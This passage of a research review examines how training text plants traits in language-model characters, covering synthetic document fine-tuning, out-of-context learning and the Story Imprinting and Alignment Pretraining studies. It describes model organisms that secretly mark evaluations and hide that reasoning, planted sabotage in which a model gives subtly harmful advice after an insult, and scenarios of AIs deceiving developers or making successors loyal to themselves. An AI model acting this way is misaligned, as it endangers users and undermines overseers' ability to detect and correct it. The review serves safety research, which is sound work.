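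In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution received 77.6% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the error that appeared in the corpus. That is 27.6 points above chance, compared with 9 points when every possible error is included. Pair accuracy is 37.4 points above chance, so it overstates the effect about fourfold.

Krestnikov had made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper. Its central experiment replaced the single false rule with several and picked one at random for each problem. Krestnikov reasoned that a model that compresses its training text would favour the correct answer, because using several false rules would also require storing which one applied to each problem. Pair accuracy in the smallest model seemed to confirm this, rising from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. But the correct share in the same models was 47.9%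 with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The extra rules had divided the false side's probability into smaller pieces without moving any of it to the correct side. Krestnikov withdrew the experiment as evidence for compression and now uses it to show how much splitting can distort the score.

A follow-up test, which used one false rule at a time and varied the number of constants in it from 1 to 64, had the same problem. As the number of constants rose, the correct answer's share against the error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% at 86 million parameters, while its share against all possible errors fell slightly, to 51.3%.

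The correct answer's share did depend on whether the model could predict the error from the problem. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 54–57% against unpredictable errors, but only 43–45% when one visible digit determined which of ten wrong offsets would appear. The saved results don't show whether the models moved towards the false answers or were just less confident in the correct one. If the finding extends to characters, conflicting portrayals need not count as scattered when the context shows which one applies.

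### Measuring characters whose traits are scattered

Experiments on characters are vulnerable to the same artefact. A model might answer half the time as Tamsin, the ferry chatbot that always mentions the tide, and half the time as one of ten other ferry chatbots, each with its own sign-off. Tamsin's sign-off would then appear in 50% of replies and each of the others in 5%. A researcher who compares Tamsin with any one of the others will find a ratio of ten to one, and may conclude that consistent documents plant a character far more effectively, even though the ten others together also account for 50% of replies.

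Evil AIs in fiction want different things, such as paperclips, revenge or freedom, so a test for only one of these goals will make the archetype seem weaker than it is. This problem affects comparisons of the probabilities of a few chosen replies. Misalignment rates largely avoid it because the judge counts bad answers of any kind.

Adding up every alternative is difficult outside arithmetic. Krestnikov could list the possible errors because a program had generated them, but nobody can list everything an evil AI might say. Long lists also cause the opposite bias. When one name in a Wikipedia paragraph was replaced at random, there were about 2,800 possible wrong versions. Even an 86-million-parameter model trained only on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct version 5.6% of the total probability, because the small probabilities of thousands of wrong names add up. A researcher summing over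 a character's possible replies would therefore need to run the same sum on a model that had never learned the character, for comparison.

Splitting can also change what a chatbot does. Developers often use low-temperature sampling, which makes a model favour its most probable continuations. If a consistent character has 30% of the probability and ten rivals have 7% each, a model that always picks the most likely reply will answer as the consistent character every time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) shows the equivalent effect with facts. Its simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, yet a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly with low-temperature sampling. This worked because experts who knew a fact gave the same answer, while the errors were spread across different answers.

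This suggests that a model might learn some traits of a diffuse archetype much better than others. If fictional AIs have different goals but nearly all deceive their creators, the model could learn deception as strongly as a planted trait without learning any particular goal that strongly. Neither Krestnikov nor *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested this with characters.

### What the small models leave out

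The main advantage of these experiments is that they can identify causes. Joshi and colleagues changed how agents' habits went together, and Krestnikov changed whether errors followed a rule. Both kept most other things the same, which nobody can do with a chatbot trained on the web.

Model size is probably less of a problem for Krestnikov's basic contrast than it first appears. Correct answers had an advantage over random errors but not over errors that followed a consistent rule, and this held up to 3.08 billion parameters, about the size of the model that Minder and colleagues pretrained. Part of the result also transferred to natural text. When Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo", models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the true version in only 46–49% of pairs. Joshi and colleagues used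 arithmetic networks much smaller than a usable language model and did not repeat the experiment at larger sizes.

The artificial text is a more serious limitation. Every equation in Joshi and colleagues' corpora begins with the name of its agent, whereas a model trained on web text must infer who is speaking. That model's Assistant may also be the patchwork of speakers that Minder and colleagues suspect. An agent's personality in these corpora consists only of how it defines a few operators, with no style, motives or values that might connect one definition with another.

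The arithmetic networks also had no later training stage. They learned about D and G while learning about everyone else, so their predictions show how characters form during pretraining. Fine-tuning is needed to test whether a model that already has its characters would respond to new examples in the same way.

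## Consistent descriptions planted in an already trained model

Synthetic document fine-tuning adds a character to a model that has finished pretraining and already contains whatever characters it learned from the web. Researchers generate thousands of articles, posts and reports that all state the same facts, then train the model to predict them. Several later studies follow a version that Rowan Wang and colleagues published on an Anthropic blog in 2025. That version was a method for changing factual beliefs, and most of the evidence about the method's limits still concerns facts, such as the right temperature for baking a cake. Only a few experiments have used it to describe how a chatbot behaves.

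### From a fictional world to a training corpus

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used the method to plant a rule of behaviour. They worked in five steps:

1. They wrote a "universe context", which describes a world where a company called Guild AI makes a family of models named X100. An X100 model adds a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognises that someone is testing it.
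2. They extracted 11 key facts from this description.
3. For each fact they generated 75 types of document, and 40 ideas for documents of each type.
4. They had GPT-4.1 write up to 10 documents for each idea, which produced 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens.
5. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on the result.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also have a model criticise and revise each draft. They mix the planted documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, usually 40,000 of each, and start every planted document with a tag that the model being trained gets as input but does not learn to produce. Without these precautions, the trained model mentions the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

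Consistency enters at almost every step, because all the documents derive from one description. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, enforce it especially strictly. They planted a preference for an animal, not a character, and told the generator to treat the popularity of bears as an accepted fact. One of their documents describes an autumn festival and mentions that bear-shaped lanterns are always the children's favourite. Another is a medical abstract about osteoarthritis in which the patient leaflets happen to show bears. A keyword filter then removed any document that contained a word like "bite" or "feral" but no word like "beloved" or "companion", although ordinary text about bears often mentions biting. This filter and two others against repetition cut the 10,000 documents per animal to about 8,000.

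Slocum and colleagues tested how much this care matters. They started with documents that contradicted the universe context in places, stated the fact vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then asked Claude to fix one kind of fault at a time. Removing the contradictions or stating the fact more directly strengthened the planted belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. This is fairly direct evidence that inconsistent documents plant a belief less strongly. However, the contradictions were accidental slips and didn't form a rival version of the fact that the model could have learned instead.

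Varying the form of the documents, however, does help. When Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents but generated them from more distinct prompts, the models answered direct questions no differently but applied the fact much more often in tasks where it mattered only indirectly. Web text about AI is at least as varied in form, but its content varies too.

How a trait is written into the training documents may also affect later training in ways that testing for the trait doesn't reveal. Tang and colleagues moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning. The trained model's measured preference stayed about the same, but a second model trained on the first one's predictions picked up substantially less of it.

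### Chatbots that a model only reads about

The Pangolin experiment predates the pipeline. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) described seven invented chatbots, each with one task, without giving examples of their replies. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's calling code, Kakapo picks out a name from the input, Narwhal reports the input's sentiment, and Quokka always declares itself helpful, harmless and honest. After training, Berglund and colleagues named a chatbot in the prompt, asked 100 questions for each of the seven, and counted how often the model replied as that chatbot would.

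GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, scored 2% before training. After training on 300 copies of a single description of each chatbot, it scored at most 6%, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it scored 17%. Adding worked examples of three other chatbots' tasks did not help unless the paraphrases were also included. Larger models did better. Even the smallest model could recall a chatbot's task when asked, so the difficulty was in acting on the description.

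At 17%, the model is far from adopting the character reliably, although some failures have nothing to do with character, because a model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code can't imitate Aardvark. GPT-3 is also weak by current standards. The experiment shows that a description alone can change behaviour, provided the model is trained on many different wordings of it.

Models performed worse when the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant made by Latent, a fictional company. Some training documents stated that Latent makes Pangolin and others that Pangolin speaks German, but none stated both. The best model scored 9%, although the GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs for one phrasing of the prompt. This harder test is probably closer to most web text about AI, because that text doesn't name the chatbots that developers later train on it.

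Berglund and colleagues also tested how later training affects a model that has read about a character. They trained one copy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on the full set of descriptions and another on the same set without Pangolin's. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and the rewarded ones become more likely. The English prompt asked for a film review from Pangolin and did not mention German. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a reply in German earned 10 more.

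The copy that was not trained on text about Pangolin wrote increasingly positive reviews but did not learn to earn the bonus for answering in German. The other copy answered in German 88% of the time after 500 updates. The description presumably made German likely enough to appear in some of the model's answers, and the reward then reinforced it. This is good evidence that planted text can change the outcome of later training. The model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot. But Pangolin had only one trait, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding one part of a character brings out the others.

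### Documents about how a model acts under test

X100 models also have only one distinctive habit, but it depends on the situation. Donnelly and colleagues report that training on the documents was enough to make Qwen add the section sign to its answer when it took a prompt to be a test. Qwen also reasoned at length about whether it should add the sign. They wanted a model that recognises tests without mentioning them, so they trained it further on edited replies that left the reasoning out.

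Without instructions about its identity, the finished model put the sign in 91% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 8% of its answers to real users' messages from the WildChat collection. When the prompt identified it as an X100, the figures rose to nearly 100% and 15%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing safety, the sign appeared in none of the answers without instructions and in 5% with the X100 prompt. It appeared in 94% when the prompt also stated that this was an evaluation. These figures can't be attributed to the documents alone, because the second stage of training included answers with the sign on tests and without it on users' messages.

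Hua and colleagues had earlier built a similar model with a corpus of about the same size. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, that model writes type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not in normal use. It treats any contact with one fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Pushing its activations towards "deployment" reduced its use of type hints. In both experiments, a model applied to itself a rule about how a kind of model behaves. This gives some support to the idea that the Assistant can acquire traits from descriptions, but the researchers chose rules that little or no other text about AI contradicts.

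### Claims that clash with earlier knowledge

Slocum and colleagues tested what happens when planted text does meet resistance. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model already trained as an assistant. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The least plausible, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

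They call a planted belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. For instance, they asked a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven. They also told models to answer from first principles, and had a second model argue with them for four turns. Most of the planted beliefs survived these tests, but the least plausible were brittle. The model with the false law of gravity used the inverse cube to solve physics problems, yet identified the law as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. The probability that a model gave to a false claim before training predicted the belief's depth fairly well, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures.

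Planting facts also left traces inside the models. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained linear readouts to tell true statements from false ones. The readouts identified most of the planted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the model's training data ended and only two of five about slightly earlier events. Identifying a falsehood this way doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieved it. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the readouts may have detected that difference.

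As with the Indonesian claim, nothing the model learned earlier contradicts the descriptions of Pangolin and X100. A new description of AI assistants in general would rarely be as implausible as the false law of gravity, because the web contains stories of both loyal and treacherous machines. But it would be harder to plant than a description of an unknown chatbot, because the model has already learned from decades of stories, news and arguments about AI. Experiments with invented names therefore probably overstate how easily new text changes an archetype. Slocum and colleagues caution that they studied isolated facts, not values or large systems of connected beliefs.

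### Fiction, satire and rumour

Much of what the web says about AI isn't meant as fact, but the evidence so far suggests that models may not discount it. Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,000 documents about the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with strongly worded notices that none of it had happened. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that the models came to believe it anyway, an effect that Mayne and colleagues call negation neglect.

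Penman repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and several planted claims. Models trained on the labelled documents identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. For the Sheeran story the figure was 22%, the same as for a model trained on the documents without labels. Mayne and colleagues also found the effect in behaviour, which is closer to the question of character. By Penman's account, a model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden showed that misbehaviour almost as often as one trained on the same examples without the label.

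Models can interpret such notices correctly when the document is in the prompt. Penman suggests that notices may have little effect in training because they make up so few of the tokens. Penman therefore trained a separate network that alters the parameter updates while the model learns from the documents. These models identified the planted content as fictional about 91% of the time, even though the text contained no notices. So a model can store a claim together with the fact that it's fiction, but ordinary training seldom produces this result.

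A more natural signal might work better than a notice. In an informal test on a single claim, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, found that attributing a document to a known fiction author reduced belief in it more than a flat denial did, but later agreed that the result was largely due to phrasing.

Labeling a story about AI as a novel therefore probably offers little protection. What the story asserts may offer some. The Sheeran documents make a claim about a real person, while a novel about a treacherous computer makes no claim about real AI systems, so a model could learn everything about that computer without applying any of it to the Assistant. None of these studies tested satire. A spoof article about a smart speaker plotting against its owners carries no notice, so readers have to work out that it's a joke. If explicit denials have so little effect in training, a model might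 well learn the story without learning that it's a joke.

Rumours differ from reports mainly in their source. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and training planted the facts equally well in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made many of the documents more generic. On this evidence, an anonymous rumour about AI that many posts repeat could influence a model about as much as the same claim from named experts.

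### When descriptions of one character conflict

Sources do seem to matter when documents disagree. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues had two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, describe 60 chatbots differently. For 40 of these, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 what the remaining 20 chatbots do.

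| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | How often GPT-3 gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The third row is the most informative. A model that reproduced the outlets' record would have chosen TechNews 75% of the time, and one that always followed the more reliable outlet would have chosen it every time. GPT-3's behavior was closer to the second model's. Conflicting descriptions therefore don't have to produce a blurred character if something in the text shows which version to trust.

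Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found a similar pattern with style. They gave each of 1,000 invented people two conflicting biographies, for instance one written like a newspaper article and one like a novel, and trained LLaMA2-7B on both. The model gave the details in the newspaper version the higher probability 64% of the time. This preference depended on which style usually agreed with other text. It disappeared when they added plain biographies of other people that supported the two styles equally, and reversed when nine in ten of those biographies supported the novel style.

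These results are compatible with the finding that credibility hardly matters. All of Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the same planted fact, so the model gained nothing by learning which sources to trust. Web text about AI does contain disagreements, and fiction might have less influence where it conflicts with most other text. But before chatbots became common, most descriptions of talking machines were presumably fiction, so other text may not have outweighed it on this subject.

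Both experiments tested only what a model recalls. Berglund and colleagues also tried a version in which the model had to act in the way the more reliable outlet described, but the early results were inconclusive. Li and colleagues' invented people have birthplaces and employers but no habits or values. No known study plants conflicting descriptions of one character's behaviour, varies their proportions and then observes how the model behaves, although one may exist.

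Researchers could design such a study with existing tools. They could write documents about Tamsin, the ferry company's chatbot, in which she refuses to guess at sailing times, and replace 10%, 25% or 50% of them with documents in which she guesses freely. In one version, the guessing would appear only in passengers' complaints, so the type of document would predict the description. In another, it would be spread at random across document types. The researchers would then fine-tune each model on replies that end with the state of the tide and count how often it guesses. If the count rose in proportion to the share of documents in which she guesses, results from consistent characters could be scaled down to fit mixed ones. If the model settled on the majority version, as GPT-3 nearly did with the two outlets, a trait described in a large minority of texts might hardly appear in its replies.

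## Stories in which rival characters behave differently

*Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, studies conflict between characters rather than between descriptions of one character. The researchers planted several types of character, all human, who react differently to the same event, then looked at whose reaction the Assistant picked up.

### From a story to a training example

The researchers generate each story with two prompts. They first prompt a model for a dialogue between someone who wants help and someone who gives it, specifying a trait for one of them. They then prompt for prose narration around the dialogue, so they can change the narration while keeping the dialogue fixed. The stories average 500–1,000 words, depending on the dataset. Names, settings and topics vary, but every character of a given type has the same trait.

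Each story then becomes a single exchange in which a user asks for a story, without mentioning the trait, and the Assistant replies with the whole text. After fine-tuning, the researchers test the Assistant in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories. They mostly use Bloom, a tool in which one model plays the user and another grades the transcript.

In many of the experiments the trait is a tracer, an arbitrary habit whose origin is easy to recognise. For example, when someone tells the helper not to do something, the helper starts working facts about bees into every reply. A chatbot has no ordinary reason to respond to such an instruction by talking about bees, so if it does, it almost certainly learned the habit from the stories. If a rival type of character talks about crows in the same situation, researchers can also tell from the animal which type the Assistant has copied.

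### Harmful advice after an insult

The first experiment planted a harmful habit instead of a silly one. In a sabotage story, two people talk politely and the helper gives good advice until the help-seeker insults the helper. The helper stays calm and friendly but from then on gives subtly harmful advice. In a benign story, nobody is rude and the advice stays good. The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories each, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 were sabotage stories. Bloom held 1,440 conversations with each model. The user stayed polite in half of them and insulted the Assistant once in the other half. The conversations covered situations that did not appear in the stories, such as adjusting an insulin dose or dealing with a circuit breaker that keeps tripping.

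After training that included 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations after an insult and in none when the user stayed polite. After an insult, the original model gave harmful advice 0.3% of the time, and a model trained only on benign stories did so 0.9% of the time. The rate of confidently harmful advice, which the researchers scored separately, rose from 9.1% with 100 sabotage stories to 27.5% with 2,000. Kimi-K2.6, an open model, gave harmful advice of any degree after 2.6% of insults before training, 18.6% with 100 sabotage stories and 59.9% with 2,000.

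Some of these answers may not be sabotage, because a chatbot that abandons its safe advice after an angry user rejects it also gets marked as harmful. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult is unrelated to the advice. In one scenario, the user mentions having photosensitive epilepsy, then insults the Assistant and asks whether to light a party with steady lamps or a strobe. GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never chose the unsafe option, while the version trained on 2,000 chose it 8.4–64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. So the 16% may partly reflect a model that gives in more easily under pressure. But the model trained on benign stories rarely gave in under the same pressure, so the sabotage stories must have had some effect.

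The benign stories make up 98% of the text, but they don't contradict the trait, because nobody in them insults the helper. Every helper who is insulted responds with sabotage, so the only opposition comes from GPT-4.1's earlier training. People on the web respond to insults in many ways, and this experiment doesn't show how a hundred saboteurs among thousands of helpers who shrug off the insult would affect the model.

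### Preferences shown only through body language

In the second experiment, the helper likes or dislikes a kind of work but never says so. The stories are about either spreadsheets or emotional support, and the advice is good in both. The preference shows only in the narration, where a helper who dislikes spreadsheets might stop typing for a moment or grip a pen too tightly. Two judge models looked for passages that named the preference, and the researchers discarded any story in which either judge found one.

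They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 such stories, then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. Its probability of choosing the spreadsheet task was 36% before training, 66% after training on stories whose helpers liked spreadsheets, and 16% after training on stories whose helpers disliked them. The preference also spread to tasks the stories never mentioned. The model trained on stories with helpers who liked spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the model trained on stories with helpers who disliked them.

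The Assistant thus stated a preference that no character had stated, which rules out simple copying of phrases. But this doesn't show that the model took on a whole character, because a general shift towards analytical work would also carry over from spreadsheets to logic puzzles.

The result was similar for GPT-4.1, but stories with neutral narration also made it choose spreadsheets substantially less often. The researchers did not investigate why. Training on stories can evidently change a model's choices even when the characters have no preference.

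### Helpful characters and their rivals

The main experiments put two types of character in the same training data. Each dataset has 8,000 stories, half about a polite, helpful adviser and half about a rival type. There are five rivals:

- a dismissive person who tries to get out of the conversation
- a sarcastic adviser whose advice is nevertheless good
- a saboteur who sounds like an expert
- a peer who works through the problem as an equal
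- a help-seeker, who is polite but asks for help instead of giving it.

In half of the stories about each type, someone forbids the character from doing something and the character starts talking about its assigned animal. The other half contain neither the prohibition nor the animal.

Bees might be easier for a model to learn than crows, so the researchers built every dataset twice, with the animals swapped, and averaged the results. If the Assistant favoured bees regardless of who talked about them, the preference would cancel out.

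In all five cases, Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful character's tracer more often than the rival's. When the rival was dismissive, the Assistant adopted the helpful character's tracer in about 50% of conversations and the rival's in about 10%. When the rival was the polite help-seeker, the figures were about 30% and 20%. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that the more a character resembles the Assistant, the more the Assistant picks up from it. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1, at lower rates, and with different tracers in which an insulted character starts to speak like a pirate or in Shakespearean English.

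These figures give a rough measure of how much overlap between characters matters. The helpful character's lead falls from 5:1 to 3:2 when the rival shares its manners and differs only in its role. Since many characters in web text are courteous, a model trained on that text would probably acquire a mixture of their habits. However, the comparison is imperfect because characters that a model writes to be dismissive or sarcastic may also differ from the helpful one in unintended ways.

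In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced the human characters with AIs and found no significant increase in transfer. If this holds up, how a character behaves matters more than whether it is an AI, and a loyal robot in a children's story would influence a chatbot no more than a loyal butler would.

### Changing the persona with a prompt

The model still contains the tracer that the Assistant seldom shows. The researchers added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of a conversation, to the models they had already trained. Models told to be dismissive or sarcastic mostly talked about the matching character's animal instead. The saboteur prompt had a weaker effect and mainly suppressed the helpful character's tracer.

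A further experiment varied the resemblance in steps. The rival in these stories is helpful, but it is sarcastic, puts a numbered list in every reply, and ends with a sentence in French. The researchers used prompts that asked for one, two or all three of these traits and ruled out the others. As they added traits, the Assistant broadly moved from the ordinary helper's animal to the rival's. The rival's animal was more common with two traits, and the ordinary helper's almost disappeared with all three.

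This is close to the test proposed for Tamsin, the ferry chatbot, except that a prompt replaces the second round of fine-tuning. Prompting for some of a character's habits brought out another habit that has no natural connection with them. But the model still favored the rival's animal when one of the two-peculiarity prompts asked for lists and French while telling it to be polite and never sarcastic, so resemblance here includes formatting as well as temperament. The model may have learned a connected character, or that French sentences and numbered lists tend to appear with crows.

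The effect doesn't require assistant training. The researchers trained the base model DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the stories without framing them as replies to a user. They then used sample dialogues to make it write as either a helpful assistant or Fred, who is irritable and would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant took after the helpful character in all five pairings. Fred took after the rival when it was the dismissive or sarcastic character, but took after the helpful character when the rival was the peer or the help-seeker.

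Simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chatbot conversations, but in the base model, mixing the stories with text resembling pretraining data substantially weakened the transfer from rival characters. The sizes of these effects therefore can't be extrapolated to web-scale training, where stories about any one type of character make up a tiny share of the text.

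A more basic limit is that each type of character is consistent, even though the types conflict with each other. Within a given dataset, helpful characters who react to a prohibition always talk about the same animal, never bees in some stories and crows in others. The model can therefore always predict the animal by inferring what type of character is speaking, which it couldn't do with a diffuse archetype.

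### Characters who differ only in their university

Helpfulness affects nearly every line of a story. To isolate a single difference, the researchers wrote stories with a university's name left blank, for instance on the helper's sweatshirt or mug, and filled in the names last. Some helpers got a famous university such as Yale or MIT, and the rest got a less prestigious one such as Wichita State. When the help-seeker admitted confusion, helpers from one group began comparing things to otters, and helpers from the other began comparing things to octopuses. The two versions of the dataset contained the same stories with the university names swapped.

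GPT-4.1 adopted the elite group's animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's in 21.7%. The elite group's animal also led when the researchers used other animals or changed the amount of narration, though the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. Kimi-K2.6 adopted the elite group's animal in 44.7% of conversations and the other group's in 13.0% at one learning rate, which is how far each training step moves the model's parameters. At the higher rate used for the rival characters, the figures were 26.5% and 23.3%, with no clear difference between the groups.

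The effect therefore seems real but sensitive to the training settings, and each story exaggerates the cue by mentioning the university about five times. The effect is interesting because no one trained the Assistant to present itself as a graduate of any university. The researchers suggest that the Assistant may resemble such graduates incidentally, because it is an expert on many subjects, or that picturing it as one helped the model do well in assistant training. They also note that ChatGPT often answers MIT when asked where it would have gone to university.

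### Opposing views assigned at random

The same method can plant opinions. In another 6,000 stories, half of the main characters argue for protecting future generations and half for helping people alive today. In one version of the dataset the elite characters all favour the future, and in another they all favour the present. In a third, the baseline, the researchers assigned universities at random, so a character's university is unrelated to their view.

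This baseline is the closest thing to a contradictory corpus in *Story Imprinting*. Each character argues one side throughout, but the characters from elite universities are evenly split between the two sides, as are those from the other universities. The researchers tested the models with 16 open questions and with forced choices between two charities. The table gives the share of future-focused answers to the open questions and the average probability of choosing the future-focused charity.

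| Training | GPT-4.1, open questions | GPT-4.1, forced choice | Kimi-K2.6, open questions | Kimi-K2.6, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Universities at random | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

Equal numbers of opposing arguments did not cancel out in GPT-4.1's forced choices, which moved from 16.3% to 69.2%. They seemed to cancel out on the open questions, where its answers moved only from 25.2% to 27.5%.

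Even the small change on the open questions is misleading, because the original GPT-4.1 often gave a mixed answer that favoured neither side, while the trained models almost always took a side. If about 27% of the baseline model's answers favoured the future, roughly 70% must have favoured the present, far more than before training. The contradictory stories had made the model opinionated, but it recommended the future-focused charity about as often as it argued for the present.

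A model that reproduced the balance of views in the stories would have scored around 50% on both tests, but GPT-4.1 was not near 50% on either. The researchers don't explain the gap. They did not train a comparison model on stories about an unrelated subject, so the shift in choices might have come from the debates or from fine-tuning on stories of any kind. Fine-tuning on neutral spreadsheet stories also shifted GPT-4.1's choices.

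The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of test. When the elite characters favoured the present, GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the future-focused charity was 28 points higher than before training but 24 points lower than the random baseline. Training therefore seems to move the model away from the elite characters' opinion in the first comparison and towards it in the second. The second comparison is better because both models were trained on the same arguments, with only the names of the universities changed. An experiment on web text has no such baseline, since nobody can reassign opinions among the web's characters and train again.

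Even compared with the baseline, elite characters influence opinions inconsistently. In GPT-4.1, the effect appears mostly on the open questions when the elite characters favour the future, and mostly in the forced choices when they favour the present. In Kimi-K2.6, making the elite characters favour the present didn't push either measure below the baseline. The animal tracers give firmer evidence of the affinity effect, probably because the original models had no view on otters. It is also unclear whether prestige works by making the claims more credible, since credibility hardly mattered in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, though their documents didn't conflict.

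### Whether the stories count against persona selection

The researchers think their results may conflict with the persona selection model. The stories are in the third person and concern other people, so they offer no direct evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. The model is also unlikely to have learned a persona in pretraining who talks about bees whenever a request contains a prohibition.

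They propose a description in terms of internal states instead. Let L(x) be the model's state just after the trigger in text x. Training on the stories makes the tracer follow L(story). The tracer will then appear in a conversation to the extent that L(conversation) resembles L(story), which depends in large part on how the speaker has behaved so far. They don't specify a measure of similarity, so this is more a way of organising the results than a theory that could have predicted them.

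Marks and colleagues predict the effect of training by asking what sort of character would give this reply to this prompt. Almost any competent assistant would write a story when a user asks for one, so training on sabotage stories should teach the Assistant very little about its own honesty. Marks and colleagues contrast a child praised for bullying with one praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act. The sabotage experiment conflicts with this prediction, because the Assistant began to behave like the character after only writing about it.

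Marks and colleagues have a reasonable reply. They already count text outside assistant training as evidence about the Assistant, and they cite Lu and colleagues, who found that the Assistant's internal representation lies close to those of helpful human professionals. If a model represents the Assistant as much the same kind of person, then thousands of stories in which helpful professionals talk about bees when someone forbids them something give it indirect evidence about the Assistant. Their account can also accommodate such a strange habit. They allow for things that no pretraining persona could do, such as using a company's own format for calling software tools, and treat them as new facts that the model learns about the Assistant. They also describe the Assistant as a distribution over personas, which makes it less surprising that a prompt can make it talk about a different animal.

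The reply saves the explanatory model, but that model can no longer predict what fine-tuning will do from the training replies alone. The behaviour of anyone who resembles the Assistant also matters, even inside a story. A prediction therefore requires knowing which characters the language model treats as similar, which the researchers' own account left unknown. Their experiments measure this for a few characters, after the fact.

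Some evidence suggests that the resemblance has limits. *The Assistant in Disguise* breaks a model's activations into features and reports that the personas a chatbot adopts in roleplay keep a core of features associated with the Assistant, while characters in generated stories lack it. If that also holds for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, the habits must have spread through something other than that core, perhaps the features for courtesy or expertise that a helpful accountant and a chatbot share.

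## Adding a consistent character during pretraining

In *Story Imprinting*, mixing the planted stories with web-like text weakened some of their effects on a base model. Two studies from 2026 tested this competition between planted text and web text on a much larger scale by adding planted text to pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about how AI systems behave in dangerous situations. Minder and colleagues added short comments by a single invented speaker. Both additions changed how the finished chatbots behaved. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on narrow sets of bad advice, the models became broadly misaligned regardless of what their pretraining data had said about AI.

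### Well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then gave them 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared four main versions:

- The unfiltered model learned from the web text as it stood.
- The filtered model learned from the same text without the documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI or hostile non-human minds. The list was deliberately broad and removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which other web text replaced.
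- The misalignment model learned from the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AIs that misbehave.
- The alignment model learned from the unfiltered text plus the same amount about AIs that behave well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety and write 4,174 test questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offer it two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers then generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice and about 2,800 in which it makes the bad one. The documents include research papers, news reports,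 science fiction and film summaries. The researchers generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions, so that these would test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

These documents describe many AIs that all choose the same way when they could deceive people or gain power, rather than a single character like Tamsin, the ferry company's chatbot, so they had little effect on the rest of the model's personality. The versions hardly differed on a questionnaire about traits such as openness and extraversion, although the alignment model scored lower than the unfiltered one on two darker traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

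The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. It includes versions that got the synthetic documents only late in training, and one trained on filtered data and documents about well-behaved AIs.

| Web text | Synthetic documents | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
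| Filtered | None | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
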